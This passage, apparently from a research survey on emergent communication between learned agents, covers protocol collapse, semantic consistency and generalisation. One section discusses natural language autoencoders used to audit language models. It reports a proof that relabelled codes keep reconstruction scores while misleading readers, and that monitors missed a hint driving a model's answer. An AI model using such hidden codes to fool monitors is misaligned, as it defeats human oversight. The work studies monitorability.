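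Despite the correlation, a poor code may have problems other than missing information. In a few runs where a stability pressure kept the speaker's choices noisy, its most probable messages were as informative as those of staged speakers, but the pairs solved only 6.5% to 9.1% of the new rules. In most failures, though, the messages themselves seem to be the problem. A new listener trained on a collapsed speaker's messages solved at most 3% of the new rules, compared with 11% to 12% for informative codes.

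In a small pilot, Capone replaced both networks with copies of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. All eight runs without the information term collapsed, including the four with staged training. With the term, seven of the eight checkpoints tested had informative codes, and these solved 6% to 8% of new three-step rules, compared with 1.3% for a control. The information term may therefore prevent collapse more reliably than staging, although the pilot also used a somewhat different reward.

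Reward-trained speakers don't always collapse. On a second library of 17 different operations, mixed training never collapsed and came within a percentage point of staged training. Capone couldn't use the number of operations, how similar they looked, how much credit one operation earned for another's output, or how valuable the message was to the listener to predict which libraries were at risk. The theory explains why collapse persists much better than when it will occur.

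Even the staged result isn't quite a success for reward alone, because the listener learned from the correct grids and the speaker's visual network had already learned to match different examples of the same rule. When the visual network had to learn through the channel instead, reward-trained pairs solved only 1.7% of the new rules and gradient-trained pairs solved 7.7%.

### Learned and engineered speakers with the same two bits

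Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, ruled out a narrow channel as the explanation for poor results by comparing a learned speaker with an engineered one that had the same four symbols, or two bits per decision. In their main task, two simulated robot arms carry a bar to one of four targets, but only one arm can see which. They also hid the bar's position and movement from the other arm so that it couldn't just follow its partner. The engineered speaker sends a fixed symbol for each target.

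| Speaker | Average success over 25 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.494 |
| Learned, two bits | 0.562 |
| Learned, two bits, after starting from a trained listener | 0.857 |
| Engineered, two bits | 0.936 |

The learned speaker did only slightly better than silence, and the difference could easily be chance. The engineered speaker's results show that two bits are enough, so the learned speaker's shortfall comes from learning.

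This speaker was already trained with gradients passed back from the listener, using a version of DIAL. Such gradients kept Capone's speakers out of the trap, but they didn't reliably do so here, probably because Capone's listener learns from correct answers, while the listening arm has to discover from reward how to move. The gradients it passes back may therefore contain little useful information. A speaker trained by RIAL, which passes no gradients, did somewhat better, at 0.691, but still much worse than the engineered one.

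To find out where learning fails, Chauhan and Bera started new runs from networks that had trained with the engineered speaker. The new speaker had to invent its own code, but its partner already knew how to use messages. Success rose to 0.857. They conclude that the channel can represent a good protocol and that training can maintain one, so the difficulty is finding one. The result fits the trap, but the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because these runs also inherited trained movement skills and had twice as much training in total.

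The failure depends on the task. When a drone had to tell a ground vehicle where to go, the learned speaker succeeded 98.3% of the time and the engineered one 99.9%. When two humanoid robots carried a box by fixed handles, they almost always succeeded without messages, since each could sense what the other was doing. All the main results come from one learning algorithm, PPO, with 15 million steps per run. Some channels that looked like failures early succeeded by 13 million steps, so more training might narrow the gap.

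Chauhan and Bera tried the extra terms from Eccles and colleagues only in the drone task, where success was 0.931, slightly lower than without the terms. Trying them in the two-arm task would have been more useful, because that task had a failure to fix.

### An aid to search or a different goal

Capone's staged runs are the best evidence that reward can maintain a good protocol once the agents have one. The last stage used the same mixture of rules that had produced the collapse, with the same reward and no information term, yet the codes stayed informative. The gradient-trained speakers also did best without the term, though their training objective was essentially the same. In these experiments, the information term mostly compensates for learning methods that are poor at finding a good protocol.

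In small games, a low enough weight on information can't make agents give up reward. Suppose the designer adds *w* times $I(X;M)$ to the expected reward. Both the reward with the best possible listener and the mutual information are convex in the speaker's probabilities, so some speaker that never randomises achieves the highest total. There are only finitely many such speakers, so when *w* is small enough, the one with the highest total also earns the highest reward. By contrast, any positive penalty on complexity makes some errors worthwhile.

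For example, suppose the listener only has to say whether the item is 0, and the speaker has two words. Using one word for 0 and the other for everything else earns full reward and carries 0.81 bits. Splitting the items evenly between the words carries 1 bit but succeeds 75% of the time. The even split scores higher only when *w* exceeds about 1.3.

Even a small weight on informativeness favours the protocol that carries more bits when several earn full reward. It therefore changes the training goal, and it works against the drift towards simple codes that Kharitonov and colleagues found.

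The conflict grows when the channel is narrow and informativeness means accurate reconstruction. Chauhan and Bera prove that the best message in their setting tells the listener what it needs to choose between actions, which may be much less than the speaker's whole observation. In one small example, a code designed for reconstruction lost 47% of the value of communication at the same number of bits. Tucker and colleagues found that agents learned faster with a higher weight on informativeness, but in their navigation games the speaker saw little that the listener didn't need.

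The same caution applies to Capone's results. The information term doesn't distinguish the rule from incidental features of the examples, but the speaker's visual network had already learned to pick out the rule. A speaker that learned directly from camera images could score well on this term by describing the lighting.

Avoiding collapse does not guarantee that training will find a working protocol. When Capone trained speakers to name 239 families of puzzle rules, messages from reward-trained speakers identified the family 9% of the time, compared with 42% for gradient-trained speakers. With the information term, reward-trained speakers still reached only 9% to 10%. Tripling the term's weight raised this to 14% in a single run. Longer messages didn't help.

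## Does task success show that messages carry meaning?

When two agents win a game that neither could win without messages, the messages must carry some information that the listener uses. A researcher can't tell from success alone what that information is about, or whether anyone outside the pair could read it.

### Success on random noise

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, in which both agents see two images and the speaker indicates the target with one symbol. They also ran a harder version, in which the listener sees different photographs of the same two kinds of object. If the speaker sees one beaver and the listener another, describing a patch of light in the speaker's photograph won't help, so the agents should have to talk about beavers. They then tested the best pair of agents from each version on random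 noise instead of photographs. The pair from the original game succeeded 95% of the time and the pair from the harder game 87%, where chance is 50%.

A symbol that meant "beaver" would be useless for telling two patterns of noise apart. The agents' internal representations don't look like concepts either. In the original game, the similarities between images were almost the same for both agents in a successful pair (a correlation of 0.98), but they only loosely matched the similarities in the image features the agents started from (0.33). The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, where 1 is the maximum, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

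The symbols still had some content. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. The speaker therefore seems to compare the two inputs and indicate which has more of some low-level property, as a phrase like "the darker one" does for either noise or beavers. The experiment is good evidence that the symbols don't name kinds of object, although the original game never required them to.

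The agents also didn't learn to extract image features themselves. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that models of this kind usually take these features from a fixed, pretrained network, so the results concern how the language relates to its input, not how the agents perceive it.

### Informative messages that nobody uses

A message can also carry information without affecting the agent that receives it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on small games in which their interests only partly coincided. In each round, both agents saw a new table of payoffs for each agent, exchanged messages, and then chose their actions at the same time. An agent's message helped to predict its own next action, but in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of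 the largest, changing the message made almost no difference to what the other agent did.

The researchers then trained new pairs in which a random message replaced each real one before the other agent saw it. The mutual information between an agent's messages and its actions stayed about the same (0.198 in the smallest games, compared with 0.202 with real messages). It fell to 0.028 when each agent used separate networks for speaking and acting. The connection was therefore a by-product of shared layers. A network learns to sort its inputs by the action it should take, and a message output that reads from the same layer reflects that sorting even without being trained. The messages were also of little use to the other agent, because the payoff tables alone predicted its partner's action about as well as the tables and messages together.

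High mutual information between inputs and messages, which several training objectives reward, isn't evidence of communication on its own. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message and measuring how the listener's behaviour changes. Switching off the channel is a less reliable test, because a network may fail on any unfamiliar input, including a blank message.

In a discrimination or reconstruction game, the listener needs the message to succeed, so success shows that the message carries information. But that information may not be in the symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, warn that agents in longer games might communicate through the number of turns they take, whatever symbols they send.

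### Semantic consistency

A speaker with fewer messages than inputs has to use some messages for several inputs. Ben Zion and colleagues ask whether the inputs that share a message have anything in common. They measure likeness by squared distance and call a protocol semantically consistent if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid M)\big]\;<\;\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

The left-hand side is the average spread among inputs with the same message, and the right-hand side is the spread of all inputs. When all messages are equally common, the condition means that two random inputs with the same message are closer on average than two random inputs.

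The gap between the two sides is the explained variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X\mid M])$, which is the variance of the average input across messages. It is zero only when every message has the same average input. Almost any protocol therefore meets the condition, so the amount of explained variance is more informative than whether the protocol meets it.

In a reconstruction game with squared error, the best protocol explains as much variance as possible. The proof assumes that the listener can learn any response to any message. For a given speaker, the best listener then guesses the average of the inputs that share the message it received. The remaining loss is

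$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}(X\mid M=m)$$

This is the unexplained variance. The total variance is fixed, so the speaker that minimises the unexplained part maximises the explained part. If any speaker the network can represent explains some variance, the best one does too, so every optimal protocol is semantically consistent. (The same loss is the objective of k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around their averages.)

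Discrimination leads to a different result. Suppose there is one distractor, drawn at random from the same pool as the target. The best listener rules out a candidate if the speaker would have used another message for it. If both candidates fit, it gives each a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. The distractor fits message *m* with probability *P(m)*, so the average loss in bits is

$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

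The sum depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. It is lowest when all messages are equally common, regardless of which inputs they cover. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that equally common messages are also optimal when there are more distractors.

The table applies both results to the items at 0, 1, 10 and 11, whose total variance is 25.25.

| Items that share a word | Sum of squared word probabilities | Success with one distractor | Explained variance |
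|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 / 10, 11 (near-item code) | 0.5 | 75% | 25 |
| 0, 11 / 1, 10 (task code) | 0.5 | 75% | 0 |
| 0, 10 / 1, 11 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 0 / 1 / 10 / 11 | 0.25 | 87.5% | 25.25 |

With any of the two-word codes, the distractor shares the target's word half the time, and in those rounds the listener guesses correctly half the time. Even the last code falls short of 100%, because a distractor drawn independently is the same item as the target in a quarter of the rounds. A researcher who saw only the success rates couldn't tell the first three codes apart. The third is technically consistent, but it explains just 1% of the variance.

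### Distance and meaning

The task code has meaning even though it explains no variance. Its two words mean "outer" and "inner", and an outsider could learn them in seconds. It explains no variance because outer items lie at opposite ends of the line.

The same is true of Ben Zion and colleagues' own counterexample, in which the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, and the speaker uses one word for each number and its negative. Every word has an average input of 0, so the code explains none of the variance in the inputs, yet it is optimal for discrimination with six words. Its words clearly carry meaning, since each one gives a number's size regardless of its sign.

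The result also depends on how the designer represents the inputs. Suppose that each of the four items has two coordinates, its position and ten times its distance from the midpoint, 5.5. The near-item code and the task code now each explain 25 out of 50.25. Semantic consistency therefore measures how well messages match the designer's chosen measure of similarity. Ben Zion and colleagues acknowledge that they assume distance reflects meaning, and suggest that for raw pixels it may be better to use distances between features from a pretrained network.

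The results for discrimination also depend on the distractors being random. Suppose inputs have labels, such as which digit an image shows. If the distractor always has a different label from the target, the loss favours messages that each cover a single label. If the distractor always has the same label as the target, the loss favours different messages for inputs with the same label, so the messages carry little information about the label. If the listener has to find a different input with the target's label, given one candidate per label, the best protocol maximises the mutual information between messages and labels. A designer can therefore build a chosen kind of meaning into a discrimination game by choosing the candidates.

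### What trained agents did

Ben Zion and colleagues tested the theory on Shapes, a set of images of single coloured objects, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The speaker sent four symbols from an alphabet of ten. In the discrimination game, agents faced 40 random distractors. To score the reconstruction-trained pairs on discrimination, the researchers treated the candidate closest to the listener's reconstruction as its choice.

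In the table, topographic similarity measures how strongly distances between inputs correlate with distances between their messages. The last column compares the average spread of images that share a message with the spread after randomly reassigning images to messages.

| Images | Training | Discrimination accuracy | Topographic similarity | Distinct messages | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
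| Shapes | Reconstruction | 32% | 0.34 | 307 | 48% |
| Shapes | Discrimination | 62% | 0.09 | 252 | 18% |
| MNIST | Reconstruction | 88% | 0.37 | 2,524 | 64% |
| MNIST | Discrimination | 79% | 0.36 | 402 | 31% |

On Shapes, the discrimination-trained agents were about twice as accurate, but their messages grouped similar images much less well. This result is the clearest evidence that a protocol can be better at the task without being more consistent.

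On MNIST, the reconstruction-trained agents did better even at discrimination. The size of their lead is uncertain because accuracy varied a lot among the three discrimination-trained runs (a standard deviation of 10 points). The number of messages used is clearer evidence. A discrimination loss favours using every available message equally often, yet the agents trained on it used far fewer. They fell well short of the optimum for their own loss, and proofs about optimal protocols don't cover that failure.

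The discrimination-trained agents' messages also grouped images better than chance. This may be because all the agents used an image network that the researchers had pretrained to reconstruct images and then frozen. Such networks tend to represent similar images similarly. The distances in the last column come from the same network, which probably favours the reconstruction-trained agents somewhat.

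Besides topographic similarity, two other measures of message structure check whether single symbols or positions in the message track either shape or colour. On Shapes, both scores were higher for discrimination, by 0.32 to 0.11 and by 0.19 to 0.04, though with large differences between runs.

Semantic consistency ignores how messages relate to each other, so Ben Zion and colleagues also define a stricter property that requires similar messages to stand for similar inputs. They prove that reconstruction produces this property if the listener is reasonably accurate and its guesses change only gradually as the message changes. The experiments didn't settle whether this happens in practice. Grouping inputs by similar messages reduced their spread by only 4% for reconstruction and 3% for discrimination on Shapes, and by 7% and 9% on MNIST.

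### Reconstruction through English

Reconstruction gives messages a systematic relation to the inputs, but an outsider still has to know what the words stand for. This seems easy to solve if the messages are in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a reconstruction game of this kind to help people understand language models. The input is an activation, a long list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer for one position in a text. The speaker, called the verbaliser, writes a short description of the activation, and the listener, called the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

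The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study. They first learn from summaries of the text that the model was processing, written by the language model Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. The trained pairs account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The messages themselves explain at least this share, because an imperfect reconstructor can only lower the figure. The messages are therefore semantically consistent by a wide margin.

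The descriptions also read as plausible English, and Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text, or even text related to the activation's content. They rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting from them to keep the messages readable. They also found that the descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

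Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words mean what they appear to mean. Let *S* be the speaker and *L* the listener, and let *σ* be any rule that swaps texts for other texts one for one. If the speaker applies *σ* to everything it writes and the listener undoes it before reading, then

$$(L\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ S)\;=\;L\circ S$$

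The reconstructions are identical, so every score based on them is too. Relabelling also leaves mutual information unchanged, just as reshuffling the signals in Lewis's game leaves the reward unchanged. But an outsider who reads the new text literally may now believe the opposite of what the old text said.

The proof concerns which codes could exist, not which ones training tends to produce. Denamganaï accepts that real autoencoders with better reconstruction might also produce more trustworthy text.

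One experiment suggests that task success is only weakly connected to whether messages carry meaning. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, starting from summaries that Claude had been asked to fill with false statements. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an autoencoder that started from ordinary summaries. But a judge, also a Claude model, rated 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims had itself fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning.

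The false autoencoder hadn't simply relabelled the true one's messages. Its summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder that learned only from the summaries' final paragraph, which describes that word, still explained 67% of the variance. Most of the score may come from a small accurate part of the message, and training may put little pressure on the rest to be true. Training does remove text that is the same in every message. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, probably because it used up space without helping the listener.

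### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï also tested what an outside reader can learn from the text, using the published autoencoders for two language models, on 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of four aspects, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then edited each account into two sets of up to eight false versions, changing one claim per version in the first set and two in the second. A monitor, meaning any system that ranks the accounts, had to rank the true one above the false ones using either the conversation, an activation from near its end, or the autoencoder's description of that activation.

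A monitor can sometimes spot the true account from the wording alone. Denamganaï therefore measured a floor for each monitor by giving it evidence from a different conversation. The reported gain is the share of the distance from this floor to a perfect score that the right evidence closes:

$$\text{gain}\;=\;\frac{\text{score}-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

For instance, a language model acting as judge ranked the true account above 61.5% of its rivals when given Qwen's descriptions. The floor was 56.3%, so the gain was 12%. The table gives Qwen's gains, first with the true account in its original wording and then with a paraphrase.

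| Evidence | Monitor | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Language-model judge | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Description | Language-model judge | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Description | Qwen's reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Description | Gemma's reconstructor | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Activation | Linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The two reconstructors turned each account and the description into activations and compared them. On the paraphrase, their gains and the probe's were too small to distinguish from zero, so the reconstructors had probably responded mostly to wording. The judge's small gain persisted, and the judge did about twice as well on Gemma's descriptions (26% and 25%).

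The descriptions were much more useful on an easier test, where the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations. The judge ranked the right account above 86% of them. The descriptions therefore convey roughly what a conversation is about, but few of the details that separate a true account from a close false one. Denamganaï attributes this to the training objective, which compares a reconstruction with one target and does not require the description to rule out an alternative.

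The near-perfect result for the conversation is partly due to how Denamganaï chose the rivals, keeping only those that a judge with access to the conversation had rejected. It is also an upper limit, because the activation comes from the conversation and the description comes from the activation, so neither can contain more about such facts than the conversation does. The probe, which learned to predict a summary vector of the conversation directly from the activation, also did poorly, so some of the details may already have been missing from the activation or hard to extract from it before the verbaliser used it.

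It is also unclear whether the reconstruction objective is the cause. Denamganaï replaced Gemma's descriptions with answers from an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The judge's gain was 19%, lower than with the autoencoder's text. This isn't a fair test of the oracle, though, because it was given an activation from a layer it hadn't trained on and only a general request to describe the text.

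### A check for private codes

Gemma's reconstructor gained no less from Qwen's descriptions than Qwen's own reconstructor did, though it had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser. With the original wording, the two gains differed by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 points either way. Gemma's reconstructor should have gained less if the poor results came from conventions that a speaker and listener develop by training together and that outsiders miss.

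The reverse comparison, on Gemma's descriptions, gave a mixed result. Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's with the original wording but 18.0 points less with the paraphrase, which Denamganaï can't explain. Gemma's pair may have some private conventions, but these don't account for a failure that both autoencoders share.

This control is weaker than it looks, because neither reconstructor could tell true claims from false ones in the paraphrased test, so both could perform equally badly whether or not the descriptions contained a code. The judge had trained with neither verbaliser, so its success at picking the right conversation is better evidence that the descriptions are mostly ordinary English.

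### Information that never reached the text

A second experiment tested more directly whether descriptions leave out what the activation contains. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Denamganaï distinguished the two cases by asking each question again without the hint. The monitors had to decide whether the hint had caused the answer, although the conversation looks much the same in both cases.

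Knowing the right answers would help a monitor guess, because hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. The cleanest comparison therefore uses questions the model got wrong even without a hint. On such questions from one of the two question sets, a probe trained to detect the hint's influence from Qwen's activations ranked a hint-driven answer above an uninfluenced one 84% of the time (95% confidence interval 67% to 96%), where chance is 50%. But no monitor gained more than 8% from the descriptions, for either model. None of Qwen's 465 descriptions or Gemma's 630 mentioned a hint.

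Here the text left out information that the activation contained. The comparison favours the probe, which learned to answer this one question, while the verbaliser had to write a general description without knowing the question. The descriptions also came from a single position in the text, so a hint might appear in descriptions from other positions. Still, anyone who used these descriptions to check why the model gave its answer would have missed the reason.

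Denamganaï proposes adding a training term that rewards descriptions for separating true accounts from close false ones, but hasn't tested it. This would bring back discrimination, with distractors chosen to make details matter instead of drawn at random. It could also reward the verbaliser for keeping to ordinary English, provided that the monitor doing the ranking stays fixed. If the monitor were trained alongside the verbaliser, the two could change what their words mean without reducing the reward.

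## Do protocols carry over to new inputs, tasks and partners?

Two agents can score near-perfectly in training with a protocol that fails on new objects, on a harder version of the task or with a new listener. Researchers seem to disagree about whether pressure for informativeness prevents this. Rita and colleagues found that a speaker trained for information alone developed a protocol that generalised worse, while Tucker and colleagues found that putting more weight on informativeness made protocols generalise better. Splitting the loss into two parts, as Rita's group proposed, resolves most of this disagreement.

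### Information and co-adaptation

The loss in the reconstruction game is the average of $-\log R(x\mid m)$, where $R(x\mid m)$ is the probability that the listener gives the true item. If the speaker sends *m* for *x* with probability $S(m\mid x)$, the best possible listener applies Bayes' rule:

$$R^*(x\mid m)\;=\;\frac{P(x)\,S(m\mid x)}{\sum_{x'}P(x')\,S(m\mid x')}$$

The actual listener's loss in any one round is the ideal listener's loss plus a remainder:

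$$-\log R(x\mid m)\;=\;-\log R^*(x\mid m)\;+\;\log\frac{R^*(x\mid m)}{R(x\mid m)}$$

Averaged over all rounds, the ideal listener's loss is $H(X\mid M)$. Among the rounds in which the speaker sends *m*, item *x* occurs with probability $R^*(x\mid m)$, so the average remainder is a KL divergence:

$$\text{loss}\;=\;H(X\mid M)\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(R^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,R(\cdot\mid m)\big)\big]$$

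Rita and colleagues call the two terms the information loss and the co-adaptation loss. The information loss depends only on the speaker and is zero when every message refers to a single item. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the listener's interpretation is from the ideal one, so it is zero for an ideal listener. In that case, maximizing success is equivalent to maximizing mutual information.

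For example, suppose the speaker has one word for items 0 and 1 and another for items 10 and 11. On hearing either word, the listener assigns its two possible items probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, though both are equally likely. The listener's loss is 1.21 bits, of which 1 bit is information loss and 0.21 bits is co-adaptation loss.

The speaker can reduce both the information loss and the co-adaptation loss, while the listener can reduce only the latter. Training therefore also pushes the speaker toward messages that its current listener already understands. Rita and colleagues prove that the same kind of split exists in discrimination games, where the information loss is the uncertainty about the target's position that remains once the message and the candidates are known.

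### Unambiguous messages that the listener misreads

In the main experiment, each object had six attributes with ten possible values each, giving a million possible objects. The agents trained on 4,000 of them, and the speaker could send up to ten symbols from an alphabet of ten. To separate the two losses, the researchers froze the speaker and trained a fresh listener on its messages until the listener stopped improving. The fresh listener's loss estimates the information loss, and subtracting it from the original listener's loss estimates the co-adaptation loss.

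Over six runs, the information loss quickly fell to about zero for both training and new objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for training objects but rose for new ones. The speaker's messages about new objects were therefore unambiguous, but its listener misread them.

Zero information loss is a weak requirement in this game. There are about ten billion possible messages, so a speaker could give every object a random message and almost never use one twice. A listener that had memorised the full list would make almost no mistakes, but one that had learned only 4,000 entries would have to guess the rest, and would get each attribute of those objects right one time in ten.

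The researchers then limited how closely the listener could fit the training objects. In the early-stopping version, they replaced the listener with an untrained one after every update to the speaker, and trained it only until its performance on a separate set of objects stopped improving. They also tried a fixed number of training steps and standard remedies that require less computation, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

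| Listener | Generalisation | Topographic similarity | Co-adaptation loss on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously, as is usual | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| With weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| With weight decay and without layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| Replaced, with early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Replaced, with the best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

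Generalisation here is the share of attributes that a listener gets right on new objects. If errors on the six attributes were independent, the rise from 0.58 to 0.95 would mean that the listener gets the whole object right 74% of the time instead of 4%. The researchers measured generalisation with another fresh listener, trained on the same 4,000 objects, so the improvement lies in the speaker's messages and not just in a better-trained partner. Regularising the speaker in a similar way didn't bring similar gains.

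A likely explanation is that a briefly trained listener can interpret only messages that follow a regular pattern, so the speaker does better by following one. If the listener memorises every training message, the speaker doesn't get this benefit. This fits the finding that accuracy on new objects fell sharply when the replacement listeners trained for more than about 250 steps.

Rita and colleagues also varied the weight of the co-adaptation loss in the speaker's objective. Removing this loss lowered generalisation by about 15 points compared with the usual equal weights. The speaker's reward then came entirely from a fresh listener that had trained to convergence on the training messages. The result therefore fits the one for overtrained listeners, since a speaker rewarded only for being unambiguous gets no reward for being easy to learn from. The researchers couldn't properly test a higher-than-usual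 weight on co-adaptation because training soon became unstable.

Early stopping also helped in discrimination games with photographs, mostly when data were scarce. When the agents trained on 1% of a set of celebrity faces, it raised generalisation from 0.39 to 0.69. With the full set, generalisation rose only from 0.94 to 0.97.

These results also revise an older finding. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reported no correlation between how compositional a protocol was, meaning how far its messages were built from reusable parts, and how well it handled new combinations. But new learners did pick up more compositional protocols more easily. Rita and colleagues found a strong correlation between compositionality and generalization when they varied the listener's training, and suggest that earlier experiments missed it because their agents all overfitted to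 a similar degree. The correlation didn't appear in the photograph games, where topographic similarity may be a poor measure of structure.

### Informativeness and unfamiliar images

Tucker's group tested transfer with ManyNames, a set of 25,000 photographs, each named in English by about 36 people. They took the most common name for each photograph, which gave 442 names, and trained agents only on photographs with a random fifth of those names. They then tested the agents on photographs that nobody had given any of the training names. In training, the listener chose between two photographs whose most common names always differed. A speaker with one word for each name could therefore earn full reward, but the informativeness term also rewarded finer detail.

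Raising the weight on informativeness, with the weights on utility and complexity fixed, generally improved accuracy on the unfamiliar photographs, both for VQ-VIB and for the other kinds of speaker. *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints* (Tucker, Levy and colleagues, 2022) had reported better transfer to harder tasks and new inputs. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy fell when the listener had to choose among 16 or 32 photographs instead of two. With 32, VQ-VIB speakers that combined four codebook vectors in each message still reached about 60%, more than three times the accuracy of the one-hot and prototype speakers.

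Much of the benefit may come simply from sending more information, since speakers trained with a higher weight on informativeness used more words with more specific meanings. Different kinds of speaker with similar reconstruction errors also had similar accuracy.

### Why both results can be right

The speakers in Rita's experiments already sent enough information to identify every object, so a stronger pressure to be informative could add nothing useful. The speakers in Tucker's experiments started with vague messages that left out details a new task might need. Adding information helps when a message leaves out details the listener needs, but not when the message already includes them in a form the listener hasn't learned to interpret.

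The two groups also mean different things by information. Tucker's informativeness term is the squared error of a decoder that trains alongside the speaker. If $\hat x(m)$ is the decoder's guess, this error splits in the same way as the reconstruction loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x(m)\|^2\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid M)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[X\mid M]-\hat x(m)\big\|^2$$

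The first term on the right depends only on the speaker. The second is a co-adaptation loss, the gap between the actual decoder and the best one. Raising Tucker's informativeness weight therefore strengthens both pressures, while Rita's experiment removed the pressure to suit the listener. Tucker's result therefore isn't evidence for training on information alone, in Rita's terms.

Unlike mutual information, squared error favours grouping similar inputs, which can help with new ones. If a speaker is trained on items 0, 1, 10 and 11 and is then given 9, it may well use its word for 10 and 11. A listener that guesses 10.5 will be off by 1.5. If words were assigned at random, the listener's guess could be far from 9.

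The tests also differ. Rita's agents had met every attribute value in training and had to convey new combinations exactly. Tucker's agents faced new kinds of object but needed to convey only enough to pick one photograph out of a few. They also saw the photographs through pretrained networks, which may have made the new kinds less unfamiliar. Tucker's agents could also be overfitting, in which case early stopping might improve their results further, but these experiments don't test that.

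### Equal information, unequal transfer

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2021) directly measured transfer across tasks in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages is a Trade-off between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*. Their speaker described one of 10,000 objects, each with four attributes that could take ten values, and the listener picked it out of a set of candidates. Once the speaker and listener had learned the game, the researchers recorded the speaker's message for every object. They then trained a new listener on 90% of these object-message pairs, in a game with a different number of candidates, and tested it on the other 10%.

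Guo and colleagues count one language as more expressive than another if new listeners do significantly better with it in some games and no worse in the rest. This gives only a partial order, since each of two languages may be better in a different game. Mutual information can't replace this comparison, because any language with a distinct message for every object has the maximum of 13.3 bits, and they found that such languages could still differ in expressivity. This fits Rita's result, since a new listener has to work out messages it has never seen, and mutual information doesn't measure how predictable those messages are.

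The number of candidates in the original game strongly affected how well its language transferred. With more candidates, one is more likely to closely resemble the target, so the speaker needs to be more precise. But as the set approaches all 10,000 objects, it also changes less from round to round, and Guo and colleagues argue that this gives the speaker less reason to send details that might be useful in another context. They tested the two effects separately. When each object's set of candidates stayed fixed, languages from games with more candidates transferred better. When the number of candidates was the same, languages transferred better if the sets had changed between rounds than if they had stayed fixed.

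With changing sets, games with 1,000 to 5,000 candidates produced the best languages. Games with 7,500 or 10,000 produced somewhat worse ones, and games with 100, 10 or 2 did worse still. The decline above 5,000 candidates could also be due to less frequent updates, because the candidates were the training batch and a larger set meant fewer updates in each pass through the data.

The usual way of training discrimination games also leads speakers to use the same message for many objects. With between 2 and 100 candidates, they ended up with fewer than 500 distinct messages for the 10,000 objects. A contrastive loss, in which all the objects in a batch serve as candidates for each other's messages, produced about 5,000 distinct messages in some games. Even with two candidates, speakers trained this way used more than 2,000. This surprised Guo and colleagues, who thought 40 would be enough,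 one for each attribute value. Forty would be enough if the speaker could see the distractor, but it sees only the target. With 40 equally common messages, the distractor would share the target's message one time in 40, and the listener would be right about 98.8% of the time. Avoiding the remaining 1.2% of errors is a weak reason to develop thousands of messages, so the surplus is still somewhat puzzling.

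Both the type and the size of the game matter. *Inductive Bias and Language Expressivity in Emergent Communication* (2020) found that languages from a reconstruction game were more expressive than those from a discrimination game. *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* argues that games about a single object encourage overfitting, and proposes having agents communicate about sets of objects that illustrate a concept.

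### Tests that need more detail than training did

A speaker may also face inputs that need longer descriptions than it needed in training. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* tested agents that had learned to send messages of up to four symbols. Some had trained on images of one handwritten digit or one coloured shape and were tested on images with two. Others had trained with random photographs as distractors and were tested with distractors of the same class or similar scenes.

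| Images | REINFORCE, familiar test | REINFORCE, harder test | VQEL, familiar test | VQEL, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 86.9% | 25.7% | 90.1% | 42.0% |
| Coloured shapes | 86.5% | 45.5% | 88.7% | 47.9% |
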